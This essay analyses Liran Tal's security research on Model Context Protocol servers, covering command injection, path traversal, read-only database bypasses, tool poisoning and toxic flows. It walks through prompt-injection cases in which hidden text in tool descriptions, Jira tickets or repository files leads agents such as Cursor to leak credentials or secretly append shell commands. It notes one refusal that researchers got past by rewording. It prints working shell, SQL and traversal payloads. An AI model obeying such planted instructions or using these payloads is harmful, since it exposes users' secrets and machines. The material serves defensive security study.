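# Liran Tal on security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers

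## Who Liran Tal is and why he sees MCP servers as a risk

Liran Tal is a software developer and security researcher who specialises in Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Since 2025 he has published demonstrations, vulnerability notices and guides about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced the standard in November 2024. MCP servers are the programs that supply the tools, and many run on a developer's own computer, where they open files, run commands or query databases for an AI assistant. Tal's central claim is that these servers often contain coding flaws that programmers have understood since the 1990s, and that connecting the servers to a language model gives attackers a new way to attack them.

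Tal had worked on the same flaws before he turned to MCP. On his GitHub profile he lists a series of his books on secure coding in Node.js. One covers command injection, a flaw that lets input meant as data run as an operating-system command. Another covers path traversal, where a file path supplied from outside reaches beyond the folder a program is supposed to expose. He also leads projects for the OWASP Foundation, which publishes free guidance on software security. According to his 2026 speaker biography on the conference site Sched, he runs developer relations at the security company Snyk. Tal (2025), in *These Aren't the Tools You're Looking For*, an article based on his talk at the AI Native DevCon conference, writes that he started looking into MCP in March 2025. About a month later he had his running joke, that the "S" in MCP stands for security. The joke was already circulating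 by then. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, credited it on 9 April to a post by Elena Cross.

Snyk sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities, so it stands to gain when developers worry about the code in MCP servers. In June 2025 it bought Invariant Labs, a research firm that makes a scanner for MCP servers called MCP-scan. Announcing the purchase, Snyk Labs (2025) described Snyk's existing code-analysis product as a "$100M+" one. Tal recommends MCP-scan in his December article, and Invariant Labs named two of the three dangers he describes there. Anyone can check his demonstrations by reading and running the code, but Snyk's commercial interest is a reason for caution about his claims on how widespread or urgent the problem is, for which he offers much less evidence.

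### How a request travels through MCP

Tal's own teaching example shows the machinery well. In Snyk's *Exploiting MCP Servers Vulnerable to Command Injection*, which he wrote in May 2025, he builds a small server that looks up packages on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. He connects it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and asks when the package nodemon had its last release. Then:

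1. Cursor already knows what the server offers, because it has sent a `tools/list` request and received each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments. The model sees all of this.
2. The model reads the developer's question, picks the tool `getNpmPackageInfo` and fills in its one argument, `packageName`, with "nodemon".
3. Cursor sends the server a `tools/call` message with that argument, perhaps after asking the developer to approve it.
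4. The server runs npm's look-up command on the developer's computer and collects the output.
5. The output goes back to Cursor as text. The model reads it and writes an answer.

A tool, then, is a function that the model can call with arguments of its own choosing. Servers can also offer resources, which are read-only data at an address, such as the contents of a file. (Strictly, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification calls an application like Cursor the "host" and reserves "client" for the connector inside it. Willison and many others call the whole application the client, which is simpler and does no harm here.)

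Two of these steps matter for security. In step 2, the developer typed a question and the model composed the argument. The specification's term for this is "model-controlled", and its main safeguard is a person who can refuse a call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification of 28 July 2026 still only recommends this safeguard, using "SHOULD", which marks advice that implementers may have reasons to ignore. Willison had urged developers in April 2025 to treat it as a "MUST". Server authors have a stricter duty on paper, since the Model Context Protocol specification for tools requires that servers "MUST" validate every input.

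In step 5, outside text enters the same context as the model's instructions. This allows prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, ticket or web page that the model reads while working. Models cannot reliably tell such text from a legitimate request. Willison complained in 2025 that people had known about the problem for more than two and a half years and still had no convincing remedy.

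### The argument from local access

This account of Tal's reasoning is pieced together from his articles. A local MCP server has the same access to the machine as the developer, including keys and files, and developers install these servers without reading the code. A model supplies the arguments passed to the server, and a stranger's text can manipulate the model. Anyone who can get text in front of the model could therefore exploit an ordinary bug that would matter little in a program only its owner could run.

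Tal is plainly right about the access a local server has by default. In the December article he says it can reach the file system, the internal network and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) advises clients to warn users that servers run with the client's own privileges. It also advises clients to start servers in a sandbox with minimal privileges, and Tal's premise about access is much weaker where this has been done. But sandboxing, too, is a recommendation (a "SHOULD") and not a requirement.

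Tal gives less evidence for his claim that nobody reads the code. He compares adding a server to typing `npm install`, because the developer pastes a few lines into a configuration file and moves on. The claim is believable and fits how programmers treat other people's packages, but he cites no survey. His figure of more than 8 million downloads of the MCP software kit measures adoption, not how many people read the code they installed.

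*Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025), by Tal's colleagues at Snyk Labs, shows how an outsider can attack a local server without connecting to it. Most local servers talk to the client over standard input and output, a private channel between two programs on one machine, so strangers can't connect to them. Tal's colleagues took a server that runs Amazon cloud commands and had a command injection flaw. They hid an encoded instruction in a comment in one file of a code repository, then opened the repository in Cursor. Cloning the repository or giving Cursor a vague prompt was not enough, but the attack worked when the developer pointed Cursor at the poisoned file by name. After that, an innocent request to list some storage folders produced a tool call with a harmless extra command on the end. Cursor still asked for approval before running it, and Snyk Labs guessed that most people would click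 yes without thinking.

The route exists, but it is narrower than "anyone who can get words in front of the model" suggests. The text has to enter the model's context, the model has to obey it, and then a person or a setting has to allow the call.

### Insecure code, poisoned tools and toxic flows

Tal's December article separates three dangers that people tend to lump together as "MCP security".

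The simplest risk is insecure code, where an honest author makes a mistake when writing a server. "MCP servers are just more software", Tal had written in April 2025 in Snyk's *What is MCP in AI?* In his conference demonstration, he created an empty file on his own machine by adding a second command to a package name.

In tool poisoning, the server's author is the attacker, so the attack doesn't depend on a mistake. The term comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025), published on 1 April, before Snyk bought the firm. Every tool has a description for the model to read, and users usually see only a short version of it or none, so an attacker can hide instructions there. Invariant Labs built a tool that supposedly added two numbers but also had an extra text argument. The description contained instructions for the model to fetch private files first and pass their contents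 in that argument. Cursor's agent followed them. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation box hid most of the argument, so the user approved the addition without seeing that the call also sent a private key.

Tal's version is a server called search-npm-packages, which looks like a harmless way to find JavaScript libraries. He hid a prompt in the tool's definition telling the model to first collect an access token for GitHub, the code-hosting site, from a settings file and send it to a remote server. The agent treated this as part of the procedure and, by Tal's account, sent the token before starting the search.

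Tal does not name the model he used or give a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. He also describes a user who clicks "Allow" while in "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent act with little or no checking. This blurs two problems that need different defences. Users who approve calls without understanding them need a better dialog box, but that won't help if the client never asks for approval, which takes a change of setting to fix.

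The model reads a tool's description slightly earlier than Tal's account implies. He has the agent reading it when the user comes to use the tool, but *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that the description reaches the model when the client fetches the list of tools, before anyone has called one. The firm therefore calls the attack "line jumping". A poisoned tool can cause harm even if nobody uses it. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in a second experiment, in which the description of a bogus adding tool made Cursor redirect emails that the user was sending through a separate, trusted server. Reading the description at installation helps only until the server changes it, a trick that Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. The problem persisted into 2026, and Microsoft published guidance about it on 30 June, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP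 Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* (2026).

Toxic flows are the strangest of the three, because they can occur even when no component is malicious and every component works as intended. According to Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025), the agent must have a tool that brings in text an attacker can write, a tool that reads private data, and a tool that can send data out. Willison and others call this combination the "lethal trifecta".

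Tal gives the example of an attack on Cursor and the issue tracker Jira, and credits it to the security firm Zenity Labs. A customer writes to a company's support address, and the message automatically becomes a Jira ticket. A developer asks Cursor to handle the ticket. Cursor fetches the text through the Jira server and follows instructions in it to read credentials from the developer's disk and send them to the attacker through an ordinary web request.

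Tal illustrates the attack with a ticket that asks outright for a credentials file. In the original account, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, Cursor refused a direct request of that sort for keys in the code repository, citing security. The theft succeeded only after Zenity Labs replaced the words "API keys" in the ticket with an innocent noun and described the secret by its appearance. When it sought credentials outside the repository, several more attempts failed before it tried a disguised and encoded request presented as troubleshooting. Those credentials were dummies, and Cursor stopped just short of sending them because the researcher had switched off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking. The "0-click" label assumes that auto-run is on and that a developer has asked Cursor to look at the ticket.

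Tal makes another slip in a separate post, *The Cursor Agentic Jira MCP Attack Explained with Toxic Flow Analysis*, where he writes that the malicious ticket executes arbitrary code on the developer's machine. Zenity Labs demonstrated the theft of secrets and did not claim code execution. One could also quibble with Tal's description of the components as "perfectly secure", because Zenity Labs had Cursor's External-File Protection turned on and found that it did not stop the agent from reading external files.

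Still, Tal's main point holds. The Jira server delivered a ticket, as it was supposed to. Cursor's makers told Zenity Labs that this was "a known issue" and that users should use only servers that access trusted content. That advice is hard to follow when a ticket queue accepts mail from the public.

### What a code fix leaves in place

If a developer fixes the npm server so that it accepts only a package name, a name with a command attached will produce an error, no matter who wrote it or how thoroughly an attacker has manipulated the model. This works because the flaw was in how the server handled its input.

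A poisoned tool has no such flaw. A reviewer who reads only its functions will pass it, because the harmful part is a paragraph of English and the damage happens through the agent's other tools. In a toxic flow, there may be no harmful part in any server. Invariant Labs (2025) wrote that judging an agent's safety requires considering every subset of its tools. With *n* tools there are 2ⁿ subsets, so ten tools give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million, even before considering the order in which the agent might use them. Code scanning checks each tool separately. Snyk, which sells code scanners, concedes this limitation in *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, but goes on to promote its newer tools as the answer. Willison, who had no scanner to sell, drew much the same distinction in April 2025 between implementation errors that are easy to fix and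 the mixing of tools with untrusted instructions, which he had no idea how to make universally safe.

The distinction is not perfectly clean, however, because repairing a server can break a toxic flow when one of the three ingredients is a bug. In a second test, Snyk Labs gave an agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, one server that fetches web pages and another that converts files to Markdown, a simple text format. A web page contained hidden instructions to read a system file and send its contents to an outside address. The agent could do this because the converter accepted any path on the machine. Confining the converter to one harmless folder removes the agent's access to private data, which breaks the flow without any change to the model. In the Jira attack, the corresponding ingredient was Cursor's ability to read files, which a code editor can hardly do without.

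## Command injection: the npm look-up demonstration and the flaws reported in real servers

The npm server that Tal built for his Snyk article is about twenty lines of JavaScript, and the flaw is in one statement:

```
const output = execSync(`npm view ${packageName}`, { encoding: "utf-8" });
```

JavaScript replaces `${packageName}` with whatever text the model supplied. `execSync` then passes the finished line to a shell, the program that interprets command lines. When the developer asks about nodemon, the line is `npm view nodemon` and nothing goes wrong. Tal then asked Cursor about a package called `react; touch /tmp/hi`, and the line became:

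```
npm view react; touch /tmp/hi
```

In a shell, a semicolon separates two commands, and the second runs whether or not the first succeeds. The shell therefore looked up react and then ran `touch`, which created an empty file called `hi` in the temporary folder. Because `touch` prints nothing, Cursor would have received only npm's usual output about react. An attacker could replace `touch` with any command the developer's account can run.

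The tool's schema did not block the attack, because it declares the package name as `z.string()`, which accepts any text. The model could have stopped the attack by accident if it had tidied the odd string to "react" instead of copying all of it into the argument. Tal's screenshot shows that Cursor's model copied the whole string at least once.

### Who types the semicolon

On its own, the npm demonstration proves that a bug exists but doesn't show how an attacker would exploit it. Tal ran `touch` on his own computer, which any developer can do from a terminal. He addresses this only in a parenthesis that mentions "poisoned Cursor rules", meaning files of standing instructions that the editor loads. In his later retelling, *Poetic Tales of Vulnerable MCP Servers*, an attacker "crafts a malicious prompt", but Tal doesn't explain how the attacker gets it into the developer's editor.

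Raul Onitza-Klugman's research for Snyk Labs, the experiment with the poisoned code repository and the Amazon cloud server, fills most of that gap. In that experiment, the attacker who writes the semicolon can be a stranger to the developer whose machine runs it. The hidden text instructed the model to add `;whoami`, which prints the current account's name, to every later call of the server's `execute_command` tool and to hide this from the user. Hidden text can also make a model call a tool that nobody requested, but a user is presumably more likely to notice an unexpected call than a few extra characters on an expected one.

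Onitza-Klugman also tested the bug without the model, using a debugging program called MCP Inspector to send `aws -h;whoami` directly to the server. The server checked little more than whether a command began with `aws`, so it accepted the input and returned his own account name.

But the code printed in the article doesn't explain that result. It splits the command into a list and starts the program without a shell, so `-h;whoami` would reach the `aws` program as one meaningless argument. Snyk Labs shortened the code for the article, and the maintainer repaired the server in two steps, so the printed code may come from the partly repaired version. The returned account name is better evidence of the flaw than the printed code. Snyk Labs reported the flaw on 8 April 2025, and the maintainer had finished the repair by 10 April.

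Tal also cites a flaw in Framelink's server for the design program Figma. The server accepted unauthenticated tool calls from anyone on the same network and put their text into a shell command, so an attacker could exploit it without a model. According to the security firm Koi, Imperva found the flaw in July 2025 and version 0.6.3 fixed it that September.

### Four servers and their scores

Between June and September 2025, advisories (public notices that describe a vulnerability and any fix) appeared for four published servers in which Tal had found the same mistake.

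CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, keeps a copy of *GHSA-6F6R-M9PV-67JW* (2025), which covers ios-simulator-mcp, a server that lets an assistant tap and type in Apple's iPhone simulator. The other three advisories are in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. *CVE-2025-53100* (2025) covers Codehooks, a server for managing databases and code on a hosting platform. *GHSA-6jx8-rcjx-vmwf* (2025) covers GitHub Kanban, which arranges GitHub issues on a task board, and *GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf* (2025) covers create-mcp-server-stdio, a starter kit for writing MCP servers.

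| Server | Tool | Argument at issue | Published (2025) | CVSS score | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ios-simulator-mcp | `ui_tap` | `duration`, `udid`, `x`, `y` | 26 June | 6.0 | 1.3.3 |
| Codehooks | `query_collection` | text of a `coho` command | 1 July | 8.6 | 0.2.2 |
| GitHub Kanban | `add_comment` | `issue_number`, `repo` | 14 July | 8.9 | none listed |
| create-mcp-server-stdio | `which-app-on-port` | `port` | 8 September | 9.3 | 0.0.13 |

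The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry for the Kanban server, *CVE-2025-53818*, first listed versions 0.3.0 and 0.4.0 as vulnerable and later only 0.3.0. Version 0.4.0 may be safe, but neither database lists a fixed version, so a cautious user would have to read the code.

All four servers put a model's argument into a shell command, yet the scores run from "moderate" to "critical". A CVSS score is a calculation from stated assumptions, which its "vector" lists in abbreviated form. The vector for ios-simulator-mcp uses version 3.1 of the system. For a flaw of this kind, which the vector treats as harming only the vulnerable component, version 3.1 adds two numbers and rounds up to one decimal place:

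- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI, for where the attacker is, how hard the attack is, what access the attacker already has, and whether a user must take part.

Whoever scored the ios-simulator-mcp flaw assumed that an attack would cause no loss of confidentiality (0) but high losses of integrity and availability (0.56 each), which gives an impact score of 5.18. They also assumed that the attack would be local (0.55) and difficult (0.44), and would require some existing access (0.62) and a user's help (0.62), which gives an exploitability score of 0.76. The two scores add up to 5.94, which is rounded up to 6.0.

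If the scorers had instead assumed an easy network attack that needs no prior access or user involvement, as the create-mcp-server-stdio vector does, exploitability would rise to 3.89 and the score to 9.1, for the same code and the same damage. Correcting only the confidentiality entry, which is surely wrong for an attacker who can run commands, would raise the score to just 6.7. Most of the gap therefore comes from the scorers' assumptions about how the attack is carried out.

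The other three vectors use CVSS 4.0 and differ in only two entries. Codehooks gets 8.6 because its vector requires active user interaction. Kanban gets 8.9 because its vector records that only a proof of concept exists. The create-mcp-server-stdio vector omits that entry, which CVSS 4.0 scores as if attackers were already using the flaw, so it gets 9.3 instead of 8.9.

The Codehooks assumptions seem the most realistic. Tal's advisory for create-mcp-server-stdio describes the impact as "User initiated", which contradicts a vector that assumes no user interaction. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54994*, the kit also communicates over standard input and output, which strangers can't access.

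### Which payloads would reach the shell

The server with the highest score has the weakest exploit. Its tool finds out which program is using a network port, and the relevant code, slightly shortened, is:

```
server.tool("which-app-on-port", { port: z.number() }, async ({ port }) => {
  exec(`lsof -t -i tcp:${port}`, ...
```

The attack Tal describes would require the model to send something like `3000; touch /tmp/hi` as the port, but the schema requires a number. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the documentation for the official TypeScript software kit, explains that the kit first checks arguments against the schema and doesn't run the tool's code if they fail.

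That documentation describes version 2 of the kit, while this server uses the older `tool()` function. Version 1 made the same check, and its strictness annoyed people because servers rejected numbers that some clients, including Claude Desktop, sent in quotation marks. At the time, the specification treated invalid arguments as a protocol error. As fredericbarthelet (2025) complained in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*, the model never saw the explanation, so it often repeated the mistake.

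A real number can't do any harm here. JavaScript writes it as digits, perhaps with a sign, a decimal point or an exponent, and the shell gives none of these a special meaning in that position. The tool does run a second shell command, `ps -p ${pid} -o comm=`, but the process number comes from the output of `lsof` and not from the model. (If two programs share the port, `lsof` prints two lines and the line break splits the command. That is a bug, but it gives an attacker nothing useful.)

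The published payload should therefore fail against create-mcp-server-stdio. Tal doesn't demonstrate an attack on this server and reuses his npm screenshot. The severity score of 9.3 is hard to defend, but he was still right to object to `exec` in a starter kit, since anyone who copies the code and changes the numeric input to text creates an exploitable vulnerability.

The high-level part of the kit provides this protection, and other MCP servers may lack it. Model Context Protocol's *Low-level Server* shows a hand-built tool that declares its argument as text but receives the number 42, which reaches the tool's code unchecked and crashes it. In a server built that way, the model would see that a port should be a number, but the server would not check the value it received.

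Tal names four arguments in ios-simulator-mcp that an attacker could fill with shell characters, and NVD's *CVE-2025-52573* repeats the list. Two of them, the screen coordinates `x` and `y`, are numbers, and the same check would block an attack through them. But the `duration` argument is text and goes into the command unaltered. One such argument is enough for an attack, so the flaw is real even though the advisory overstates it.

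Kanban's `issue_number` is text too, despite its name. The line that Tal singles out runs when a call also asks to close or reopen the issue:

```
gh issue close ${args.issue_number} --repo ${args.repo}
```

An issue number of `1; touch /tmp/hi #` turns this into `gh issue close 1; touch /tmp/hi # --repo owner/project`. The `#` makes the shell ignore the rest of the line, which would otherwise be passed to `touch` as arguments. The npm demonstration needed no `#` because the package name came last. This attack should work on the published code, but the advisory's "proof of concept" reuses the npm screenshot, next to a sentence about the command `ps`, which this line doesn't use. Tal seems to have copied the text from one advisory to the next, and none of them shows an attack on the server it concerns.

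Tal describes the Codehooks flaw at greater length in Node.js Security's *Command Injection Vulnerability Discovered in Codehooks MCP Server*. The server's helper function runs `coho ${command} --admintoken ${config.adminToken}` through `exec`. Its developers removed the secret token from the output but did nothing to secure the input. The command `query --collection users; touch /tmp/hi #` would therefore create the file `/tmp/hi`. Tal shows the helper but not the code in `query_collection` that assembles the command, so readers have to trust his claim that an argument from the model reaches the helper unchanged.

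### Removing the shell, and what remains

Tal's main remedy is to replace `exec` with `execFile`. Node.js' *Child process* documentation explains the difference: `exec` starts a shell and gives it a line of text, while `execFile` by default starts the program directly and passes it a list of arguments. Snyk's *Building Secure MCP Servers* repairs the npm tool this way:

```
execFile('npm', ['view', packageName], ...)
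```

Now npm receives `react; touch /tmp/hi` as a single argument and fails to find a package of that name. The semicolon has no effect because no shell interprets it, and the same is true of `&&`, `|` and `$()`.

But npm also interprets its arguments, and it treats anything that begins with a dash as an option. In an example from the Node.js documentation, `execFile('node', ['--version'])`, the argument makes Node print its version number. If the model supplies `--version` as the package name, npm prints its own version number. Programmers call this argument injection. It is harmless in this case, but npm also has an option that changes which registry it contacts, and some programs have options that write files or run other commands.

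The usual defence is `--`, which by convention tells a program that everything after it is plain data:

```
execFile('npm', ['view', '--', packageName], ...)
```

Tal recommends both measures in his Kanban and create-mcp-server-stdio advisories. The fix in Snyk's guide uses only the first, although the guide separately advises checking names against npm's naming rules. That check must explicitly reject a leading dash.

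The sample code in Tal's Codehooks article is less reliable than his advice. One line puts the separator in the wrong place:

```
coho ${sanitizedInput} -- --admintoken ${config.adminToken}
```

The untrusted text comes before the `--`, so `coho` can still read it as options. The server's own `--admintoken` comes after it, so a program that follows the convention would treat it as data and the login would fail. The command still runs in a shell, where `--` has no special meaning, so a semicolon works as before if the earlier cleaning misses it. Tal plainly knows about argument injection, because his next paragraph cites a real case in the npm package blamer.

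A worse problem is that his allow-list checks only whether the first word of the command is `query`, `list` or `status`. The command `query --collection users; touch /tmp/hi #` starts with `query`, so it passes. Tal's own attack string in the same article also starts with `query` and would pass too. The check for `aws` that Onitza-Klugman had defeated has much the same flaw.

A third sample permits only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. This blocks the semicolon, but it also rejects the spaces in a legitimate `query --collection users` and accepts `--version`. Such a pattern suits a single value, such as a collection name, if it also forbids a leading hyphen.

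The `execFile` sample for Codehooks is safe from shell injection but doesn't work as printed. Tal uses `await` on `execFile`, which returns a process object instead of a promise. As a result, `stdout` is a stream where the code expects text, and the error handling doesn't catch failed commands. The missing step, shown in the Node.js documentation, is to wrap `execFile` in `util.promisify`.

On Windows, npm is a `.cmd` file, which `execFile` cannot launch by itself, so Snyk's repaired tool would fail there. A developer might then turn on the function's `shell` option to get the tool running, but that brings back the original flaw.

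For a package look-up, the best suggestion in Snyk's guide is to query the registry's web interface instead of running npm. This avoids the shell and option parsing, and it works the same on Windows. The server must still encode the package name before putting it in a URL.

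## Path traversal and "read-only" modes: security checks that did not hold

A server can avoid the shell entirely and still hand over the wrong file. Path traversal needs only `..`, the name for the folder one level up. Snyk's teaching example is a resource that serves a project's workflow files, which tell GitHub how to build and test the code. A client asks for `pipeline-workflows://release`, and the server turns the name into a file path:

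```
path.resolve(process.cwd(), '.github/workflows/', `${decodedName}.yaml`)
```

Here `process.cwd()` is the folder in which the server is running, say `/home/ana/shop`. The name `release` leads to `release.yaml` in that project's workflows folder. If the name is `../../../notes/plan`, `path.resolve` works through it from left to right:

1. It starts in `/home/ana/shop/.github/workflows`.
2. The first `..` takes it up to `/home/ana/shop/.github`.
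3. The second takes it to `/home/ana/shop`, and the third to `/home/ana`.
4. It adds the rest and returns `/home/ana/notes/plan.yaml`, which is outside the project.

The server then opens that file without comparing its location with the folder it meant to share. (An attacker may have to write each slash as `%2F`, because a plain `{name}` in such an address normally stands for text without slashes. The sample decodes the name before using it, which turns `%2F` back into a slash.)

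Snyk published two versions of this code, neither with a byline, and both have errors. The version in Snyk's *Preventing Path Traversal Vulnerabilities in MCP Server Function Handlers* tries the name with `.yaml` and then without it, which would let an attacker reach any file if the code could detect that the file exists. It checks with `if (accessSync(filePath))`, but according to Node.js' *Synchronous API* documentation, `accessSync` returns `undefined` on success and throws an error on failure. JavaScript treats `undefined` as false, so a missing file stops the handler and an existing file counts as missing. The line that reads the file therefore never runs. Replacing `accessSync` with `existsSync`, which returns true or false, would make the sample work but also make it vulnerable to path traversal.

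The version in Snyk's later guide to building secure servers drops both the faulty checks and the second attempt without `.yaml`. Given a request for `../../../../../../etc/passwd`, this server would look for `/etc/passwd.yaml` and fail, although Snyk writes that it reads `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on a Unix machine. It also can't read the SSH keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens that Snyk names as more valuable targets, because none of those files ends in `.yaml`. The flaw is real, but it exposes only YAML files, such as another project's configuration.

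Tal had already published a safer design in June 2025, in Snyk's *How to build Node.js MCP Servers that Expose Data Resources to LLMs*. The server it describes keeps a fixed list of resources and looks for an exact match with the requested address. It never builds a file path from the client's text, so `..` has no effect.

### Mastra's documentation server

Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, has an MCP server that lets coding assistants read its documentation. GitHub's *GHSA-XH92-RQRQ-227V* (2025), the advisory for a flaw that Tal reported (CVE-2025-61685), reproduces the code meant to prevent path traversal. A function called `readMdxContent` checks whether the requested path is in the documentation folder. If it isn't, the function logs a traversal attempt and returns `{ found: false }`.

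The code that calls this function treats `found: false` as an ordinary missing page. It then passes the original path to a second function, `findNearestDirectory`, which suggests nearby pages without checking the path.

Tal asked Cursor for the documentation at `../../../../../../../../`. That path led eight levels up to his home directory, and the server listed the folders there as suggestions. They included `.claude`, `.cursor`, `.gemini` and `.BurpSuite`, which belongs to a web security testing program. Such a list could show an attacker which tools a developer uses and where to look next. File contents did not leak, because the check still protected the function that reads them. The list went only to the model and to Tal's screen, so an outsider would need another tool to send it out.

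Tal typed the prompt himself, telling the model to "Try again" and to use the path exactly as given. This suggests that the model had earlier refused or corrected the path.

The advisory's CVSS vector gives a score of 6.5, based on a high loss of confidentiality. Exposing a list of folder names seems closer to a low loss, which would reduce the score to 4.3.

Tal recommends two fixes in Node.js Security's *A Directory Traversal Vulnerability I found in Mastra AI Frameworks MCP Server*. One is to return an error whenever `found` is false. This stops the leak but also removes the suggestions for people who merely mistype a page name. The other is to add the path check to `findNearestDirectory`, which keeps the suggestions. But the existing check has a weakness that Tal doesn't mention:

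```
fullPath.startsWith(path.resolve(docsBaseDir))
```

This check compares the paths as text, so if the documentation folder is `/srv/docs`, a file in `/srv/docs-private` passes because its path starts with the same characters. Code that copies the check would have the same flaw.

The records differ on which version is safe. GitHub's text lists versions up to 0.13.18 as vulnerable, while its structured data gives 0.13.8 as the last known affected version and 0.17.0 as the fix. Snyk's *Exposure of Information Through Directory Listing Affecting @mastra/mcp-docs-server package* (2025) gives 0.13.20 as the fix. None of them lists version 0.17.0 or later as vulnerable.

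### Testing the recommended path check

Anthropic's own Filesystem server made the same text-comparison mistake. The server is meant to let a model read and write files only in folders the user has approved. Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate approved `/private/tmp/allow_dir` and then asked Claude to list `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`, a separate folder next to it. The server allowed it. Beber reported the flaw on 30 March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 7.3.

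Snyk's recommended check avoids this error by adding a separator, the slash between folder names, to the end of the approved path:

```
if (!requestedPath.startsWith(normalizedBase + path.sep)) {
  throw new Error('Path traversal detected');
}
```

With `/srv/docs` as the base, the path must now start with `/srv/docs/`, so `/srv/docs-private/plan` fails. An absolute path such as `/etc/passwd` also fails, and so does a path that uses `..` to leave the base directory, because the code resolves it before comparing. Throwing an error also prevents the Mastra mistake, as long as no later code catches the error and carries on.

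The check does not stop symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere. A program that opens such a link gets the target. `path.resolve` works only on the text of a path, so it does not detect links. If `/srv/docs/notes.txt` links to a private file in the home directory, its path passes Snyk's check and the server reads the private file. An attacker could supply such a link in a code repository, since Git can store symbolic links and Snyk's sample serves a `docs` folder inside the current project.

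Anthropic's developers had tried to handle links, and Beber's second flaw (CVE-2025-53109) was in that attempt. Shortened, with a made-up helper `allowed()` for the comparison, the code was:

```
try {
  const realPath = await fs.realpath(absolute);
  if (!allowed(realPath)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return realPath;
} catch (error) {
  const parent = await fs.realpath(path.dirname(absolute));
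  if (!allowed(parent)) throw new Error("Access denied");
  return absolute;
}
```

`fs.realpath` follows a link to its target. The `catch` block was meant for new files, which have no real path yet, so it checks the folder that will contain them. But it also catches the "Access denied" error from three lines earlier. After correctly rejecting the link's target, the server therefore checked the folder containing the link, which was allowed, and approved the request. Mastra's server also detected a bad path and then continued.

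Beber used the link to read a protected system file and then to write a file that opened the Calculator app at the next login. In his unusual scenario, the attacker already had an account on the same Mac and could type prompts into a copy of Claude running under a more privileged user.

Adding a separator would have stopped Beber's demonstration, because he put his link in a neighbouring folder, `allow_dir_evil`. It would not have stopped the same link placed in `allow_dir` itself. A check for reading files has to resolve both paths on disk before comparing them:

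```
const base = realpathSync(baseDir);
const target = realpathSync(path.resolve(base, userPath));
if (!target.startsWith(base + path.sep)) throw new Error("Outside folder");
```

The server should then open `target`, not the original path. Someone with write access could still replace the file with a link in the short gap after the check, so it's safer to run the server under an account that can't read private files. Developers continue to get these checks wrong. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (April 2026) describes a path traversal flaw in the `is_path_allowed` function of an unrelated filesystem server.

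### "Read-only" database servers

Tal found a similar error (CVE-2025-59333) in a database server by ExecuteAutomation. GitHub's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) shows that the server's `read_query` tool accepted any query that began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for retrieving data. A query that begins with `SELECT` can also do more than retrieve data.

The server's PostgreSQL library accepts several statements separated by semicolons, so `SELECT 1; CREATE TABLE hi (id int)` passes the check and creates an empty table. A `SELECT` can also call functions. Tal used one `SELECT` to start a five-minute sleep, a second to find that query's process number, and a third to end it by calling `pg_terminate_backend`. PostgreSQL normally lets an ordinary account end only sessions belonging to its own role or to roles it is a member of, so the danger is much greater if the server uses an administrator's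 account or shares one with a live application.

Even a single statement with no function call can get past the check. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT 1 AS id INTO hi` creates a table.

Tal's formal classification of the flaw, "Improper Access Control", fits better than "SQL injection", the term used in Node.js Security's *The Tale of the Vulnerable MCP Database Server*. SQL injection normally means that data inserted into a query has changed it. Here the model supplies the whole query, so the usual fix of sending values separately from the query doesn't help.

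The score of 8.1 is based on an attacker being unable to change any data, which contradicts the advisory's warnings about chained queries and functions that update tables. Rating the loss of integrity as high would raise the score to 8.8. GitHub gives 1.1.0 as the last affected version and lists no fix.

The database company Xata took a better approach. Its server ran each query inside a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL itself refuses to change ordinary tables, however the query is worded. But according to Snyk, the server accepted several statements at once, so an attacker could send `COMMIT` to end the transaction, followed by a statement that writes to the database. The flaw has no CVE number.

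Tal also found a way around the read-only mode of the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. In *CVE-2025-58337*, Chen (2025) announced the flaw for the project on 4 November, credited Tal and told users to upgrade to version 0.6.0. The notice contains no code, so it isn't clear which check failed. OSV's *CVE-2025-58337* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 5.4, well below the score for ExecuteAutomation's, although the vector for the Doris flaw does include changes to data.

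Apache's list of advisories includes two later flaws, both fixed in version 0.6.1. Tomer Peled of the internet company Akamai found that attackers could run unintended SQL statements and bypass the server's query validation. Another researcher, cherno.x, found an ordinary SQL injection flaw. The server inserted a database name from the user directly into a query and ran it without the caller's permissions. Anyone who followed the November advice and stopped at 0.6.0 was still exposed to both flaws.

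### Filtering queries and limiting the account

Snyk's guide offers several defences for database servers, and they differ a lot in strength. One filters out queries containing suspicious text, such as `copy`, `sleep`, or a name starting with `pg_` and followed directly by a bracket. A second allows only one statement per call. A third gives the server its own database account, which can only read chosen tables. The table shows how these defences and ExecuteAutomation's original check would treat some harmless test queries.

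| Query | Must start with `SELECT` | Snyk's text filter | One statement only | Read-only account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
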